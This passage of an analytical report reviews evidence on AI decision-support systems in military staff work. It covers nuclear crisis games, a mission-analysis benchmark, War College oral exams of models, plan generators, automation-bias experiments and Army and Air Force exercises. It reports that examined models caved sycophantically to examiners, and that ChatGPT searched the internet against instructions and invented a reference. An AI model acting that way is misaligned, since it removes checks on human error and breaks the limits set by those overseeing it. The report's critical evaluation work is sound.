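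The game also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser step it had chosen. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war once.

Payne found that a model can look restrained in one set of tests and act very differently once the prompt mentions a time limit. All three models now have successors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Payne's results don't show how these would behave.

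### Crisis games and staff work

These findings largely don't apply to an AI-DSS used for summaries and document searches. Summarizing fuel reports for an officer doesn't require a model to play a president, beat an opponent or win territory, so the model's escalation score is almost no help in predicting whether its summary will leave out a battalion. Payne also agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

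The objection is weaker when the model drafts options. A commander who receives three courses of action usually chooses among those three. If the model never suggests withdrawing or offering terms, the commander's freedom to decide helps only if someone on the staff thinks of those options. Deadlines are also routine in staff work. A staff could test for the deadline effect Payne found without running a nuclear game, by giving the model the same situation with and without a time limit and comparing the options it drafts.

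*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests staff tools more directly by giving them a real staff task, *mission analysis*, in which a staff reads everything about a situation and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which helps build military planning systems.

### Twenty models write a staff brief

Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and lists of forces. The documents were deliberately incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Twenty models each had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs against 1,257 specific requirements written by experts.

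Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, getting 62 percent of the items right. Grok 4.6 got 58 percent, Claude Opus 5 got 56 and GPT-6 Astra got 53. With only ten scenarios, the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance.

The models did best on requirements they could meet by copying an answer from one document. Together they met 58 percent of these, 49 percent of those that involved combining facts from several places, and 33 percent of those that called for a judgement no document stated. They were good at listing the limits on an operation but poor at working out what the commander would need to know for later decisions.

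About 60 percent of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one scenario about an operation to protect civilians in Cuba, a table named seven governments that had offered help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong, but could not have known from the brief which embassies to call. Another brief that the same model wrote from the same documents named all seven governments.

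That difference suggests running the model more than once as a simple remedy. Muse Spark met 59 percent of the requirements for what a brief should contain. If two of its briefs missed things independently, together they would cover about 83 percent (1 − 0.41²). The real gain would probably be smaller, because every brief is likely to miss the hardest judgements. Somebody would also have to merge the two briefs.

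The benchmark also penalises specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Its weighted score is

S = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / (points for all requirements)

Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, and each mistake deducts 9 or 5. Suppose a brief has three requirements, one of each value, and one possible mistake that deducts 9. Meeting the two most important requirements and avoiding the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875, while meeting all three but making the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. This scoring suits planning better than a simple percentage, because one false claim about the enemy can do more harm than several omissions.

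The grading model found an average of about four of these mistakes per brief. That number is less reliable than the finding about omissions. Four qualified planners graded a sample of the same items, and the grading model agreed with their majority 78 percent of the time. For the most serious mistakes, however, the planners found about 9 percent and the grading model found 45 percent. There were only 22 such cases, and confusing wording seems to explain part of the gap. The team corrected 13 items before the main test.

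The word limit also caused some omissions. Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30 briefs, and the graders did not see any text beyond 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra always stayed within the limit, but its weighted score rose from 0.485 to 0.563 when the limit was removed. The limit had kept it from including some relevant material, though it still omitted much without the limit.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed differently, because its content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence without explanation. All nine concerned just two of the ten crises. On the other briefs, it did about as well as Claude Opus 5. A military version might have a different filter, but a buyer would need to test that version on realistic material, since a staff could use the model for months before facing a crisis that triggers the filter.

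Newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra's weighted score was 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4's. Giving models more time to reason produced no consistent gain. Developers have already released successors to some of the tested models, so the test's best score may soon be out of date.

No human staff took the test, so it is hard to judge whether 62 percent is good. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. A human team might also miss a third of the requirements, especially under time pressure. If so, a model's much faster draft would be very valuable, provided that the staff treated it as a draft and looked for what was missing.

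### Passing the War College exam

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has compared models with human standards more directly. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that faculty panels gave four models the college's oral examination in February and March 2026. ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 answered aloud, without course materials, and then took follow-up questions.

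All four models passed. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+, and one examiner called Claude "definitely better than most students". This is good evidence that commercial models can discuss strategy knowledgeably and at the level the college expects of its graduates.

The follow-up questions revealed weaknesses that the grades did not show. All the models tended to back down when an examiner disagreed. Claude answered a challenge about a planning error with "Of course. You're right", and Grok agreed at once when told that its answers were too operational. In an AI-DSS, this tendency could remove a useful check on human error. If a mistaken colonel questions a correct warning, the model may withdraw it, and the colonel may then feel more confident than before.

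The models also performed worse as the examination went on. Gemini's answers became repetitive by the third question, and examiners compared it to a tired student. ChatGPT searched the internet despite an instruction not to and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. The voice software, which also garbled Gemini's speech, may have caused some of the decline, so performance might decline less in typed conversations.

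Eight volunteers graded the models, and all knew they were examining machines. Each gave several scores to the same performance, but the statistical tests appear to treat the scores as independent and so probably overstate how certain Claude's lead is. Newer versions have since replaced the models. Boyce and colleagues think that the brevity of most answers may be temporary, and that the decline over a session needs more research.

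### Course-of-action generators

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, is the best-measured recent trial of whether a plan would work, rather than whether it reads well. Bombers and fighters had to destroy a target behind layered air defences in a two-dimensional simulator. The attackers had to follow their plan exactly, while the defenders could react.

The researchers' own planner divided the work among several AI agents. One looked for routes, another assessed the situation, and a third coordinated the aircraft. Its plans succeeded in 61 percent of simulated battles. Under the same conditions, single models succeeded less often, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 at about 49 percent, GLM-5 at 13 percent and Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 3 percent. Newer versions have since overtaken these models, so the gap may have changed.

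The study's summary reports a 19.4 percent improvement over a single model. This is the relative increase in success rate, from 72 to 86 percent, in battles against a simple opponent. Huang and colleagues also removed one agent at a time. Without the route-finder, success fell to 65 percent, below the single model's 72 percent.

The results depended as much on the opponent as on the planner. The table shows the share of battles that each model's plans won against three kinds of defender in the easier of two settings.

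| Who wrote the plan | Simple defender | Defender run by GLM-5 | Defender trained to predict movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% | 67% | 4% |

Qwen's plans looked fairly good against GLM-5, a general language model, but nearly always failed against the other two defenders. A staff that asked one chatbot to write a plan and another to play the enemy could therefore become much too confident in the plan.

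Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans on paper, and compared both rankings with the simulator's. The published ranks give a correlation with the simulator of 0.82 for the model and 0.96 for the experts. One plan sent aircraft into the enemy's field of fire and suffered severe losses in the simulator. The model ranked it fourth, while the experts and the simulator ranked it sixth. This example shows that a plan can be sensible as text and still do badly in simulation. Seven plans are too few to show that experts are generally better, and the simulator isn't a real war.

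COA-GPT, an earlier generator from 2024, takes a mission description as text or images and produces plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). Its developers judged the plans by the results of simulated battles. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that the developers did not check whether the plans followed military doctrine. Current models are far more capable than those of 2024, so COA-GPT's results are a poor guide to what such a tool could do now.

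*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, September 2026) used a simple program, not a language model, to generate plans for two sides in 50 artificial scenarios. The friendly side won 92 percent of the time when the enemy made one random response, but 82 percent when the enemy picked the best-scoring of eight responses. A plan generator, including one based on a language model, will therefore probably look better than it is if it is tested against a single enemy reaction.

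Vidra and colleagues also found an error in their own test of whether framing a scenario differently would change the plans. At first the new framing made no difference, because the software stored it without using it. When rewording has exactly zero effect in any test, there is reason to suspect a similar error.

Other recent papers propose systems without measuring their performance. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (April 2026), Park, Shim and Kim describe a system designed to cover planning from the first analysis of terrain and enemy to the choice of a plan. They note that public evaluations of such complete systems remain limited.

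*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating agent would split each request among specialised agents, and a person would have to approve anything that affected weapons. The team has not built a prototype, but they propose how to test one. Besides speed and agreement with experts' plans, testers would measure how many recommendations come with a complete trail of evidence, how often planted instructions mislead the agents, and how often people overrule them. These papers are useful for deciding what to build and measure, but they provide no evidence that such a system would be robust.

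### The shortage of defence benchmarks

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan report in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* (CSIS, 2025) that the number of benchmarking studies on language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent of the total concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biological threats, leaving very few on planning, logistics or intelligence work.

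The count comes from a simple search of one public repository, so it misses secret tests and may misclassify some public ones. A share of 2 percent isn't necessarily too small, since most uses of language models have nothing to do with war. The more serious problem is that the studies cover so few of the tasks that staffs give to these models. Since the count, MA-Bench and the War College examination have begun to cover more of them, but MA-Bench tests only one step of American planning and the examination had only eight examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the Pentagon has no standard AI safety benchmarks that it can enforce.

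General benchmarks are a poor test of how well models would do in military planning. Jensen and Atalan point out that many use fixed questions with clean data and clear answers, while a military staff works with doubtful reports about an enemy who is trying to hide. They suggest testing models as one would test junior staff officers, on whether they understand what the commander wants and can cope with ambiguity.

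They also call for *uplift studies*, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Such a study would provide the human comparison that MA-Bench lacks. It would take about 20 team-weeks if planning teams wrote two briefs for each of the benchmark's ten crises, one with a model's help and one without, and each brief took a week. Different teams would have to write the two briefs for each crisis, because a team that had already analysed the crisis would do better the second time, with or without the model.

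## Experiments on whether people catch the system's errors

The usual defence of a brittle AI-DSS is that a person makes the final decision, but this only helps if that person can tell the system's good advice from its bad advice. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are valid and 20 are mistakes. An officer who approves everything lets all 20 mistakes through. Rejecting half the list at random would, on average, let only 10 through but also lose 40 valid targets. An officer who checks well might approve 76 valid targets and 4 mistakes. An experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong advice and count how people respond to each.

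### Trusting too much, too little, and forgetting how

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of *commission* by accepting a box that the software wrongly drew around a farm truck, and an error of *omission* by missing a launcher because the software did not draw a box around it.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

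People may also lose skills that they leave to a machine. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, warns that thinking skills can decay this way and become too difficult to regain when people need them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a related worry called moral deskilling. Soldiers who seldom weigh hard choices themselves may get worse at it.

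This is plausible, but neither article measures it in a military staff. The experiments below can't either, because skills don't fade in a session of a few minutes. In a proper test, one group of analysts would use the software every day for months while another worked by hand, and then both would work without it.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

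People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

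Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, since about half the suggestions were correct. The participants had also identified only about 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. The AI's advice was wrong in only about half of the easier rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent,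 after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

This is good evidence that future officers are better than other young people at resisting wrong advice, but it doesn't show that their training is the reason. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of choosing a military career or getting into West Point.

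Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of rounds and civilians in about 45 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. Their round counts give reason to doubt this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, but the problem looks bigger than that, and the true rate of aversion may be much lower.

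The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6 percent). The civilians hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible if such descriptions are true. In this experiment, however, the correctness of the advice was random under both descriptions, so the reassuring description made cadets more willing to accept advice that was no better. A supplier's exaggerated claims might have the same effect in a real headquarters.

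### Random advice about drone strikes

People did much worse when they had no way to check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them half the time, at random.

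Participants chose between two possible answers. When the robot disagreed with their choice, they reversed it in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their first answers had been right 72 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65 percent online, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent after the robot disagreed, so they would have done better by ignoring it.

The robot's random agreement also misled people, raising their confidence in their answers by about 16 percentage points. Its appearance made only a small difference. People reversed their answers 68 percent of the time with a talking humanoid on a screen and 65 percent of the time with a machine that gave its opinions in a text box.

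Much of the effect seems to come from people's doubts about their own answers. Participants who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66 percent confident in it, compared with about 49 percent for those who changed theirs. Participants also never learned whether their earlier decisions had been right, so they had no direct way to discover that the robot was useless. An intelligence staff can be in the same position if nobody finds out who was in a building.

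The experiment tested memory more than target recognition, and Holbrook and colleagues say it doesn't resemble real military procedures. It also didn't compare the system with a human adviser, and people might defer just as readily to a colleague.

### Soldiers with something to check

The software may have little effect on people's decisions when the evidence is in plain view. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 film clips each, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. The stranger might be carrying a weapon, or only a camera or phone. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of target-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

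The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this was because the cadets were confident in what they saw for themselves. A small effect is still possible. If the 972 decisions were split evenly among correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight percentage points between any two groups. The set-up also gave the software little chance to be useful, because a label reading "rifle" adds nothing for someone who can already see the rifle, and armed forces mostly want detectors for things that people would miss.

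The largest of these experiments on military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI-DSS. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

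These results are strong evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. They are weaker evidence that soldiers catch errors, because people who approve fewer strikes may be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike. According to the abstract, the detailed information led to more thoughtful evaluation, but it also removed people's extra caution about the machine, which is an improvement only if the machine's targets are valid.

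*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior American officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to descriptions that differ in several features at once so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. The officers reported more trust in AI when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight.

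Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. But the survey measured which systems officers say they would trust, not whether they would notice a mistake. The field study *Robots in the moral loop* has a similar limit. Its participants received ethical advice from a robot or a human, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People can sincerely believe this and still change their minds when a machine disagrees.

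### From the experiment to the headquarters

Horowitz and Kahn originally saw no reason to expect the public to differ from military staff on a task as simple as identifying aircraft. The West Point results suggest otherwise, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. Figures from civilians may therefore overstate how often trained staff would follow a system's wrong advice. Cadets aren't experienced staff officers either, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

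Laboratory experiments don't reproduce some of the pressures of war. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that some civilian findings about people and robots should transfer easily to military use, for instance from searching fields for weeds to surveillance. They expect others to transfer badly, because injury, exhaustion or the death of a team leader can change what people decide when given the same information.

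Even the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate in the existing results. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. None of the experiments with published details showed people the software's confidence in each answer, though the description of the adviser's testing came closest. This is a serious gap because image models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. A useful experiment would give analysts a confidence score that is accurate at first but becomes inaccurate when the terrain changes.

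Several features of these experiments probably made people look more vigilant than they would be at work. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants had to answer before they saw the advice, which resembles one of the remedies Holbrook and colleagues propose for overtrust. An analyst using Maven may see the yellow box before making a judgment. The advice in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time, whereas a good system's mistakes are rare and easier to miss. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

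The aircraft experiments also tested only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect omissions, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Omissions may be the more important problem for a detector that misses half the launchers in a forest, or a language model that leaves facts out of a brief.

Real staffs also have some advantages. They can ask a colleague, wait for data from another sensor or call the unit at the scene, and they have more reason to be careful than a student taking part for a small amount of course credit.

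### Reliability or fit

In most of these experiments, the advice was either right or wrong. Pfaff, who heads a research department at the US Army War College, argues that reliability is the wrong standard when a language model drafts plans or predicts what an enemy will do. He borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between *puzzles*, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and *mysteries*, which have no objectively correct solution. Locating the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, while judging what the enemy intends or which plan is best is more like a mystery.

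Developers can test a tank detector against known tanks and retrain it, but they can't do the same with a plan because nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed. Pfaff therefore wants commanders to judge how well the people, software and procedures together fit the situation. In each planning cycle, they would ask whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, whether it helps the staff form plausible explanations, and whether the staff changes its view when events contradict it.

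He also cites a warning from John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. But when a tool makes fewer errors, people can catch a smaller share of them and still let fewer through. If a tool is wrong 20 percent of the time and an alert staff catches 80 percent of its errors, uncaught errors make up 4 percent of its advice. A tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time is safer even if nobody checks it.

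The warning makes more sense for a brittle tool. If the reliable tool were moved to a new region, it might be wrong 30 percent of the time. If its good performance in familiar conditions had led the staff to stop checking, all those errors would get through. If the staff had kept checking as before and still caught 80 percent of the errors, 6 percent of the tool's advice would be wrong and uncaught.

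However, good teamwork can't fully make up for an unreliable tool. The ICRC warns that users who are willing to examine a complex system's output may be unable to, because they can't see the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. If the software leaves a launcher off the map and no other source has reported it, the staff won't know there is a launcher to discuss.

Most plans also contain puzzles. A plan to cross a river depends on how much weight the bridge can bear, how much fuel the tanks have and where the enemy's guns are. A staff can check a model's answers to all of these. It can even score forecasts of what an enemy will do, if there are enough of them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

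(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and a model that does worse than that over many forecasts is probably doing harm.

A war may provide too few similar forecasts to test a planning aid's reliability, and a staff that acts on a warning may prevent the event it was warned about. Pfaff is therefore right that reliability can't be the only standard for a planning aid. But he also accepts the usual tests for software that classifies objects or describes the current situation, and a planning aid relies on that information. A buyer should require a good record on those tasks before asking how well the tool helps with questions about what will happen.

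### Approval without time to verify

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was a serving commander or software maker.

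Their testimony is expert opinion, not a measurement of how staffs behave. The Israeli experiments give some reason to think soldiers would want to check a machine's recommendations, but they may not have time to do so. To illustrate the change of pace, Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day.

If checking a target properly takes two hours, checking 50 a day takes 100 hours of work, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If each approval takes five minutes, one person can finish the list in just over four hours and still record a human decision for every target. Volume matters even when the system is accurate. If 2 percent of the 50 are mistakes and nobody catches them, the force attacks one wrong target a day, or 365 a year. A human-led process that produced 100 targets a year and got 10 percent wrong would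 attack 10 wrong targets a year.

An army can either hire more people to check targets or approve fewer targets. The ICRC also points to "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. This gives up some of the speed for which armed forces buy an AI-DSS, but a staff planning to strike a fixed target such as a building can often wait.

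## Exercises and operational tests

In an exercise, soldiers use an AI-DSS together with its network, its hardware and the rest of the staff, often for days and against an opposing side. Exercises therefore reveal problems that an image benchmark or a one-hour experiment can't, such as antennas that overheat or soldiers who can't tell jamming from a faulty radio. An *operational test* is a trial of a system by its ordinary users under conditions meant to resemble combat. Many exercises partly serve as operational tests, but armed forces also hold them to train people and improve equipment, and the organisers choose which results to publish.

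### The XVIII Airborne Corps

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven system in August 2020, with disappointing results. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven, said the trial showed "the art of the possible", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Some soldiers doubted that AI could help artillery at all.

The corps then improved the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the work ran in 90-day cycles. Developers built a new version, soldiers used it in an exercise, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the software and note what annoyed them. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task to see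 whose approach worked best.

During this work, soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is good evidence that a staff can cope with a brittle model, but coping depended on soldiers being able to see the errors and having engineers within reach. Engineers went with the corps on several deployments abroad. A unit whose links are down may have to manage without engineers.

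In 2022 the corps's 20-person targeting cell matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco describes the 2003 cell as widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. By 2024 the corps could also send a target electronically to the firing unit in under a minute, C4ISRNET reports.

These results measure staff size and speed. If two cells each processed 100 targets a day, and one got 5 wrong and the other 15, these measures would not show the difference. They also would not show how 20 people would perform if an enemy jammed their links or fed them false reports.

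Exercises are a good place to measure accuracy, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets. The corps's evaluations compared Maven's image recognition with that of human analysts, who scored higher, but image recognition is only an early step in the process. The published accounts don't include the share of the cell's final choices that were right.

Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually support 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss an obvious mistake, but it is very little time to check who is inside a building.

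### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared planning software with human teams in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, software made planning seven times faster without leading to more mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

In the second experiment, DASH-2, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to write tools for choosing aircraft and weapons to use against a set of targets. People using ordinary methods produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate.

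Accounts of the software's accuracy differ. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of its plans would not fully work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official article by Henley, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The accounts are compatible if the human plans contained about as many errors as the software's.

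Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to check the solutions to one problem. The extra options are therefore useful only if the software can also discard the bad ones or put the best first.

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, American, British and Canadian operators had an hour to work on unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship adrift at sea. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce a plan and that 48 percent of their plans were viable. The software was up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

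The software may have improved less in those few months than the change between rounds suggests. The 97 percent figure is for the best tool, while Claude was describing the DASH-2 software in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave further reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under pressure and outside their normal training. One operator was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

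Weather may also have made a difference. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced events such as a closed airfield. This left less chance for errors like the one Claude described, in which a sensor was unsuited to the weather.

The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced joint staff would do. But staffs in a real war will often be tired, junior and facing something new, and DASH-3 suggests that software could help them a great deal if it has complete, well-organized facts. In the field, someone would have to keep those facts organized as they changed.

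Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, the whole process would be right 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). One participant called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Neither account gives how often people working with the software noticed and fixed the other 20 percent, which would be the most useful figure for a commander.

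### A security warning about the Army's new platform

The Army has held much larger trials of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that combines radios, computers, shared data and applications for planning, tracking units and flying drones. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), it has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around software from the defence company Anduril. NGC2's AI tools depend on all its other components.

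On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, warned in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open all its applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

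Missing logs would also make AI errors harder to trace. If a false enemy unit appeared on the map, staff would struggle to tell whether a sensor had failed, a model had mislabelled a truck or an intruder had put it there.

The Army replied that the memo was part of its process for finding and fixing such problems, and that it had already reduced the risks. Anduril called the findings outdated, and Palantir, one of its partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's reply is reasonable in that security reviews exist to find flaws in prototypes, but lax control over who can see what is a more basic fault than a bug in one application. That same month Anduril was advertising a live-fire exercise in which howitzer crews using its system fired in seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays, but those speed results did not reveal the security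 problems.

By August 2026, officials were describing a much stricter routine in which every application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it, and scanning continues afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. This suggests progress, although the officials' descriptions don't include a new count of vulnerabilities.

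### From Colorado to the Mojave

The 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 in a series of exercises. One in December 2025 met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). After another in early 2026, Army evaluators judged the radio and satellite links resilient and effective but added that the exercise had not stressed them "to the fullest capacity", according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

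Ivy Mass, in May 2026, was a much harder test. For the first time, the Army attacked the platform with jamming, cyberattacks and interference with satellites and navigation together. It used 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*. Exercise organisers often only tell a unit that an enemy is jamming it, a practice called *white carding*. At Ivy Mass the soldiers' equipment actually stopped working properly, although other devices had to simulate GPS jamming because of US rules.

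Attacks that only partly disrupted communications were the most effective. When the opposing side cut communications completely, soldiers realised what was happening and switched on equipment to find the jammer. When it made the network slow and unreliable instead, they assumed their own equipment was faulty and wasted time trying to fix it. Performance fell without soldiers recognising the cause, which is the opposite of graceful degradation. The commander of the opposing side said his team was only moderately more experienced than the soldiers it attacked, so a practised enemy might do even better.

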